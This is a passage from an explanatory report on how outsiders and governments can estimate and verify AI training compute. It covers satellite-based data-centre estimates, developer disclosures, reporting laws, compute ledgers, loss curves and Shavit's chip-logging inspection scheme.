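Most estimates are less accurate than that. The product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI also calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it tuned the model using the same comparison figures, so the model may be less accurate at sites without them.

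Epoch AI's analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave a figure of 1.5 GW. They noticed because no building of that size could use so much power, but they might have missed a mistake that gave a more plausible figure. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

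Permits are a second source of evidence. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites. A permit also describes what a company plans to build, which may differ from what it builds.

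### From megawatts to chips at Abilene

One example is the data centre at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Eight buildings would need 1,176 MW, and dividing by the default PUE of 1.4 leaves 840 MW for the computers. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, put IT power at 824 MW on 1 November 2026.

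The next step is to work out which chips are inside. Few operators disclose this, so Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened. For Abilene it estimates a mix of Nvidia's B200 and B300. A B200 in this type of server can draw 1.2 kW by itself. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by about 1.74 to include its share of the servers and network, which makes 2.09 kW. If all the chips were B200s, the number would be:

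824 × 10^6 W / 2,090 W ≈ 394,000 chips

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting the chips to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. It uses the peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. For an H100 this is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site would have 986,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's published figure of 1,019,000.

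Abilene could train at about 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s if its chips achieved 40% of their peak. It would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 34 hours.

Outsiders can follow a site like this as it grows. When Epoch AI could confirm only the first four buildings as operational, it listed the site at 412 MW and 509,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly half the later figures.

### How much of the world's computing is in the database

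On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. By that interval, 21% to 70% of the capacity is in places the database does not list. The estimate of Bitcoin's hash rate, by contrast, includes all miners who mine for payment.

The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate. Epoch AI calculates it from chip sales, using financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Coverage has also grown slowly. In September 2026 the database had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since the earlier count raised coverage by only two percentage points, while companies kept installing chips elsewhere. Epoch AI prioritises large sites and acknowledges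 that the many below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

Even when a data centre's capacity is well known, it may be unclear who uses it, because AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. A large new data centre is therefore weak evidence that anyone is about to train a frontier model there.

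### Horinger and the view into China

Only three of the 86 sites in the September database were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify and warns against treating the count as a guide to where companies are building. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, and Epoch AI used regulatory filings and drone images for Abilene. It had to rely much more on satellite images for a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

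Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe rows of nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. They exclude the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. This leaves four finished buildings, for which the cooling model estimates 286 MW of IT power. In its database entry, *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI reduces this to 216 MW by assuming that servers fill only 76% of the racks, the reported figure for the surrounding district.

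The images also helped show which buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite records the different colours of an image. By August 2026 three of the four buildings showed such signs, and those three accounted for 170 MW of the power.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate which chips the site held. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared the number of 910Cs with the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Horinger would have about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites,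 although the sales figure is also an estimate.

The table sets Horinger beside three American sites, using Epoch AI's latest figures. The last column is IT power divided by H100-equivalents.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
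| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2,099 |

Horinger needs 2.6 times as much power as Abilene for the same peak speed. Someone who estimated China's AI computing from its electricity use, assuming American chips, would overestimate it by about the same factor. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing, so the problem also arises within the United States.

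Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger was 7% the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is good evidence that China had no known site near the size of the American leaders. It is much weaker evidence about China's total computing, which could be spread over many smaller sites, or about deliberately hidden sites.

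### Estimating a single training run

To get from a site to a model, an outsider must also guess how much of the site the training run used, how long it lasted and what utilisation it achieved. Suppose a run took half of Abilene for 60 days at 40% utilisation:

1,019,000 × 0.5 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP

Suppose that the site's capacity could be off by a factor of 1.4, the share of the site by 2, the duration by 1.5 and the utilisation by 1.3. Satellite images can help reduce only the error in capacity. If all four errors went the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 5.5. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical combined error would be a factor of about 2.5, which gives a range from 8 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27.

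The other familiar method, 6 × parameters × tokens, avoids the hardware but needs two numbers that many developers no longer publish. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov explains how a guess at these numbers can go wrong. Nesov had estimated the computing behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series partly from what Anthropic charges for it. A price and a plausible profit margin suggest how much computing the model does for each token, and so how many parameters it uses at a time. The guess was 650 billion such parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens:

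6 × 650 × 10^9 × 78 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's statement in December, Nesov thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each more likely, which makes 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 × 10^9 × 27 × 10^12 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate of total compute fell by a factor of four, although the number of parameters fell by less than a third and the tokens per parameter by half. Nesov derived the amount of data from the model's size, so any error in the size affects the compute estimate twice, once through the parameters and once through the data.

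When a developer discloses neither the hardware nor the model's size, an estimator can use test scores instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. An estimator can fit a line to the scores of models with known training compute on a scale like this, then read off the compute typical of a new model's score.

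This assumes that the new model's developer gets as much ability out of each operation as the other developers did. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the comparison models were a year older and the estimator made no correction, the compute estimate would be about six times too high. The method is also of little use to a regulator who wants to judge a model's ability from its training compute, because the estimator has already used that ability to work out the compute.

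### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Developers rarely give outsiders a chance to check these estimates, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a partial check possible on 4 December. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many had used far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

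McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, backslashN reports. Developers now add this stage after a model has learned from text. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can take a great deal of computing, so leaving it out could have explained part of the gap. It is less clear whether the figure includes the computing that Anthropic used to generate training data, which the European Commission's definition would count.

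Epoch AI's published figures allow only an indirect comparison. If its figure for xAI's 2025 model Grok-3 is right, most of the 2026 Claude models used less computing than Grok-3. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend continued. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 170 times Kaplan's figure. Kaplan's figure does not contradict the projection, which is for late 2027 and for the largest run by any company. But a leading developer was evidently making progress even though most of its models did not follow that trend.

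Anthropic had plenty of chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the 8-bit peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, or 0.7% of that. Most of the money must have gone to other work, such as serving customers and running experiments. An outsider who observed Anthropic's data centres and assumed that a large part of them trained one model for months would have overestimated that model's training compute many times over.

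Kaplan's figure is still Anthropic's own claim, and the company has an interest in it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been urging lawmakers since June to lower their compute thresholds to 10^25 FLOP, and models that do well on less than 10^26 FLOP support its case. No outsider can yet confirm the figure. Nesov's revised estimate does not confirm it, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it.

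### If strong models need less computing

Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. If so, outsiders can learn less about a company's models from the size of its data centres, and small sites matter more.

The commenter backslashN calls this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips than expected, some of those groups will be too small for inspectors to be watching. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

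At 40% of its 8-bit peak, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. At half that speed, which is typical of 16-bit training, the run would take 36 days. Horinger is 18 times smaller than Colossus 2, but it could still train a model of the size Kaplan describes.

Much smaller sites could do it given more time. The next table assumes that a developer has 150 days, that its chips are as efficient as Abilene's and run at 40% of their peak performance, and that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year.

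| When the run takes place | Training compute for the same ability | H100-equivalents needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 9,700 | 7.9 MW |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 1.3 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 270 | 0.2 MW |

All three are far below the size at which Epoch AI is likely to notice a site, and the last would fall outside even the planned US survey of data centres above 1 MW. An observer who counts floating-point operations has to keep revising estimates of how much AI capability a given number of them can produce. Bitcoin has no equivalent problem, because better machines make hashes cheaper without reducing the number needed to mine a block.

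The situation may not be this bad for monitoring, for several reasons. Kaplan's statement was about most Claude models, and Nesov points out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without making it false. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and later methods are three times as efficient, someone copying it today would still need 10^26, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be well above the thresholds, though Nesov had previously expected 6 × 10^27. These numbers are as uncertain as the earlier ones for Opus, but even without them, Kaplan's word "most" leaves open the possibility that the models that worry governments most also take the most compute.

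The table also assumes that a hidden developer has the best algorithms. Companies guard these closely, and finding them also takes compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it. A small secret site might therefore reproduce a large company's discoveries but have trouble getting ahead of the company. Plan A would remove this protection by publishing the algorithms.

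Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithms would have improved as fast without the growth in data centres. If not, a limit on the world's total capacity would also make training runs shrink more slowly, and the sixfold rate in the table would not last. Total capacity would then remain a useful guide to how fast the whole industry can advance, even if it were a poor guide to one company's latest model.

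The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which says that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. A developer with 1,600 H100-equivalents may be able to match the best model of a year ago, but the leaders have since built better ones. If the older model could already help someone build a weapon, a new model that matches it would be just as dangerous.

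Satellites are unlikely to find a site that needs only 8 MW, so the only other way to detect one from outside is to compare the number of chips sold with the number located. Present estimates are far too rough for that. In January 2026 the world had at least 15 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of those would fill fifteen sites of 9,700 each, but Epoch AI's confidence interval for the share it has located is 49 percentage points wide.

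## Compute reports by AI developers, required and voluntary

An AI developer knows which chips ran each job and for how long, so the simplest way to learn the size of a training run is to ask the developer. Governments have begun asking, and in 2026 some developers published figures voluntarily. But developers report these figures themselves and, unlike Bitcoin miners, still get paid if what they report is false.

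### Laws with a compute threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the model's safety test results.

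The order also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. That threshold is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, and the Abilene data centre now has the equivalent of ten times as many. Owners would have told the government their computing power, which Epoch AI has to estimate from cooling fans. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

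The European Union's AI Act is still in force and requires more detail. Developers must notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An annex also lists what developers of general-purpose models must record in their technical documentation, including the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The documentation requirement also covers smaller models, unless the developer releases them openly. The developer keeps the documentation and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on request. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate of training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

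Officials could check these entries against each other. On the assumptions used earlier for H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 GWh. If a developer reported 110 GWh of electricity for that run, the AI Office would have reason to ask what the rest was for. But a developer that doesn't know its energy use may calculate it from the amount of compute, and then the two entries will agree even if both are wrong.

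California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It requires developers above the threshold to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to report how many operations they used. The threshold only determines which developers have duties, and developers judge for themselves whether they have crossed it.

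Under all four measures, then, the developer does the calculation. They differ in what happens to the result.

| Measure | Who sees the number | Who can check it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department, if it asked | No audit required | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities on request | AI Office can demand documents and test the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
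| California's SB 53 | Nobody outside the company, as a rule | Attorney general, by going to court | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody outside the company, as a rule | Attorney general, and a new state oversight office | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The penalties differ too. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, which might be about $70 million. The AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

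Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If so, the law does not require reports on those models, even though one larger model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. The public would know that a model had no report, but not whether its training had used 9 × 10^25 operations or a tenth of that.

### Deciding what to count

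Even an honest developer needs rules for what to count when reporting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything a project uses, including abandoned branches and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported a direct cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of V3's teacher, a stronger model called DeepSeek-R1.

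The rule for counting compute can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its final training run and another 3 × 10^24 on versions it discards. The European Commission lets developers leave out discarded experiments, so this model stays under the 10^25 threshold. Casper and colleagues prefer a rule that would include them, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and require the developer to notify the Commission.

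Casper and colleagues would make two main exceptions. Developers could leave out work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as filtering illegal images from the training data, so that the threshold doesn't discourage it. They could also leave out the computing behind open models that other people have released. Because both exceptions invite disputes, Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that justifies every exemption and estimate and that an auditor can examine. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can lower its computing total by paying people to write data, which is expensive but takes no computing, or lower its spending by generating the data with a model, which takes a lot of computing.

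Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objects more broadly that frontier AI laws largely assume better models come from more pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Companies have been turning to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. California's law partly meets this objection. It counts the compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the finished model uses when it reasons.

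### Anthropic's figures

In September 2026, shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together, Anthropic published the share of its computing that went to each use. The figures appear in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic said it included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

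Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing for safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company considers this a low estimate. It excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing behind the classifiers that screen for misuse. Anthropic also says that safety research often needs less computing than training does, so the share is a poor guide to how much effort the company puts into safety research.

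News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 interprets it as safety research's share of AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets it as the share of all R&D computing used by AI-driven research. The second reading fits better with one of Anthropic's ideas for slowing down, limiting the share of computing available to AI research agents.

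Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed either number. The company calls the measurements a prototype and plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Until then, readers have to trust Anthropic's total, its sorting of jobs into categories and its choice of week.

A month later, before it sold shares to the public, the company had to disclose compute figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing puts the cost of computing in the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The filing's cover states that no regulator has judged its accuracy, so this is still the company's own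 account. But investors can sue over a materially false statement in it, which gives the company's lawyers and accountants a strong motive to check.

Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate. If more than half of $8.9 billion went to R&D over 26 weeks, Anthropic spent at least $170 million on R&D computing in an average week. If July was similar, safety research received at least $10 million of that a week. The weekly total would pay for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP or thousands of small experiments, and neither source shows which it bought.

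### A ledger of chip-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to report such shares regularly and make them checkable. The paper aims for a slowdown in which companies keep their chips running but move them from improving AI to other work, such as serving customers. Outsiders would therefore need to know how each company divides its computing.

Each company would keep a database that accounts for every hour of every chip. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and who started the job. Entries for research jobs would also link to the code, the data and any further jobs they launched. Entries for inference would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was fed back into training. The company would also keep the transcripts, except where a customer's contract forbids it.

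People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define this category precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as permitted work can't contribute much to capabilities.

Finally, the company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. For example, a hypothetical company with 1,000 H100s and 800 B200s might count each B200 as 2.5 H100s. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, it would have to account for 336,000 H100-hours and 268,800 B200-hours in its ledger.

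| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Public category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | B200 | 168,000 | 420,000 | Capabilities R&D |
| Coding agents helping with that training | B200 | 33,600 | 84,000 | Capabilities R&D |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | B200 | 40,320 | 100,800 | Non-capabilities R&D |
| Answering customers | H100 | 201,600 | 201,600 | Serving customers |
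| Answering customers, with answers reused in training | H100 | 20,160 | 20,160 | Customer work trained on |
| Screening for misuse | H100 | 50,400 | 50,400 | Safeguard classifiers |
| None | Both | 90,720 | 131,040 | Idle |

The total is 1,008,000 H100-equivalent hours, and the two capabilities entries add up to 504,000. The company would publish:

capabilities R&D = 504,000 / 1,008,000 = 50%

The other shares are 20% for serving customers, 13% idle, 10% for non-capabilities research, 5% for safeguards and 2% for customer work that feeds into training. Without the weights, capabilities research would be 33% of chip-hours, because this company does its research on its fastest chips. If the company counted a B200 as two H100s, the share would be 46%. Under the proposal, companies would therefore publish their conversion ratios.

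A disclosure might appear every two weeks, explaining the method, estimating the error and listing any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. A project that used 10% of all computing outside capabilities research would have a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used 1% would have a 26% chance per report, but about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in eight reports.

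Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, then moving to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

They do not think the basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, since companies under pressure could game it. They claim that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead. This is their estimate for a proposed system, and only a trial could show whether auditors would achieve it. By comparison, the estimate of Bitcoin's hash rate over a difficulty period has an error of 2.2% and needs no auditor.

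With a 6% error, the ledger would be much better at checking a company's overall pace than at catching one forbidden training run. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. If the error is six percentage points of the total, the true share might be 26%, which is still a large cut. But 6% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for eight runs of 10^26 FLOP.

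A limit set as a share of compute also weakens as companies add chips. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 3.3. Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, 20% of it would match the original 66% after about ten months. A lasting limit would also need the total number of H100-equivalent hours, which is more sensitive information than a percentage.

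### Publishing loss instead

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, taken before reinforcement learning begins. He published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, along with one unreleased model, and suggested that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor AI well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when companies add chips, so it would reflect progress that a count of operations misses. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own curve, which goes back to 2023 and includes three unreleased models, according to 机器之心. But Kaplan also saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example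 of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Loss is also hard for outsiders to check. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Nobody without that data and the models can repeat the test.

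### Who should see the reports

Companies have commercial and security reasons to keep compute figures secret. A rival that knew how much computing went into a model could judge how good the developer's algorithms were and whether a large run was worth copying. A full ledger of compute use would be worse, since it would show which experiments a company considered worth thousands of chips. A thief or a foreign intelligence service could also use it to find the systems that held the newest models.

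Secrecy also prevents people with no connection to a company from comparing its figures with satellite estimates, electricity data and the company's other statements. Within two days of Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain had worked out that OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times faster than it had from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. If companies can publish their loss curves, they can probably publish a few percentages without too much competitive harm.

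A middle course is to show the details to a regulator or auditor in confidence. The AI Act does this with training compute and energy. The auditor's version was tested between August and October 2026, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team saw data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, though it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. The team concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, which no outsider could have established from satellite images.

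But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Those rights matter because a company could otherwise remove the awkward parts of an audit without anyone knowing.

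The best arrangement is probably to publish the shares, the method and the auditor's doubts, and to leave the ledger with the auditor. An independent body would have to choose the auditor, or at least be able to replace it, because an auditor that depends on the company for access has a reason not to offend the company.

Confidential reports work less well between countries. The US and Chinese governments each have little reason to believe an auditor from the other country who says that a company there has slowed down. Either government could demand to send its own inspectors, but companies would then have to show a rival country the records they least want to share. It could instead ask for evidence that the company doesn't write, such as logs made by the chips.

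## Shavit's proposal for chips that log training

In 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard University, described how chip logs could let a government check a training run without seeing the developer's secrets. The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how training had produced it. Inspectors would use a register of chip owners to find and examine a random sample of chips. Nobody has built the whole scheme, but later proposals for verifying AI agreements reuse most of its parts.

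Shavit assumes that a developer might cheat, but only if it could still appear to obey the rules. Such a developer has to get past every one of an inspector's checks, because failing a single check would reveal the cheating.

### What the chips record

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips. Each chip holds millions or billions of weights, which change with every training update. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments. It copies that chip's weights to the developer's own storage, computes their hash and saves the hash where only the firmware can write. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could load a harmless model just before it.

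The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it commits the developer to them, because only the original weights will match it if an inspector later asks to see them. In Bitcoin, a hash below the target is evidence of work because so few guesses produce one. A logged hash of weights is evidence of training only if the developer also shows how it arrived at those weights, since any list of numbers can be hashed, even one that nobody trained.

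The log is only as reliable as the firmware. Chips would have to reject firmware the manufacturer had not signed, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that kept logs. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which has no weights to record. Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the developer had agreed to have monitored.

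### How many chips to inspect

Shavit relies on inspecting chips in person rather than having them send in their logs over a network. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, but most attacks of this kind leave damage. The inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner either presents those chips or ships them to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

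Suppose a forbidden run uses 1% of the monitored chips, and each of them has logged a hash from it. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not belonging to the run. If the inspector checks 300 chips, the chance of finding at least one that does is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The total number of chips hardly matters. Checking 300 chips works as well among 10 million as among 100,000, provided that the run uses 1% of the total in each case. If the run uses only 0.1%, the chance of checking at least one of its chips falls to 26%.

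A chip that logged nothing during the run holds no evidence of it. If chips log f times a day on average, the chance that a chip logs at least once in t days is 1 − e^(−ft). In Shavit's examples, chips log once every ten days on average, which gives 95% for a 30-day run but only 50% for a week. For a run that uses a share u of the chips, and an inspector who checks s of them:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − u × (1 − e^(−ft)))^s

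The table gives the number of chips an inspector must check for a 95% chance of catching a 30-day run.

| Share of chips in the run | If every chip has a log | One log per ten days | One log per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 31 | 115 |
| 1% | 299 | 314 | 1,155 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,152 | 11,557 |

Logging more often than every ten days would barely help with a run this long. It would also slow training, because the other chips may have to wait while one is frozen.

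A developer gains little by changing the number of chips in a training run and how long it lasts. If the developer uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors make more rounds before the run finishes, and Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. If it uses more chips for a shorter time, the run leaves the same number of hashes on more chips, so a sample is more likely to include one of those chips.

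Hashes from before a run crosses the legal limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training at that point. The calculation therefore applies to runs that reach twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, an inspector can use half the limit as a working threshold.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

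The same method can be applied to the world's 15 million H100-equivalents as of January 2026. Catching a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 inspectors, and catching one of 10^25 FLOP would take about 115. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and catching a run of that size would take about 1,150. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a government would need six times as many inspections as the year before to keep catching models of the same ability, even if nobody makes another chip.

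### Replaying parts of the run

When an inspector finds a hash, the developer has to explain it with a training transcript. The transcript contains the program's settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and full snapshots of the weights saved at intervals. Training with the same settings and data gives almost the same result each time, so an inspector can repeat it. But repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original.

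Shavit's solution draws on Proof-of-Learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling disputes over who owns a model. It relies on snapshots of the model saved during training, which only the original trainer should have. A checker picks only a few pairs of neighbouring snapshots. For each pair, the checker starts from the first snapshot, repeats the updates that led to the second and sees whether the result is close to it.

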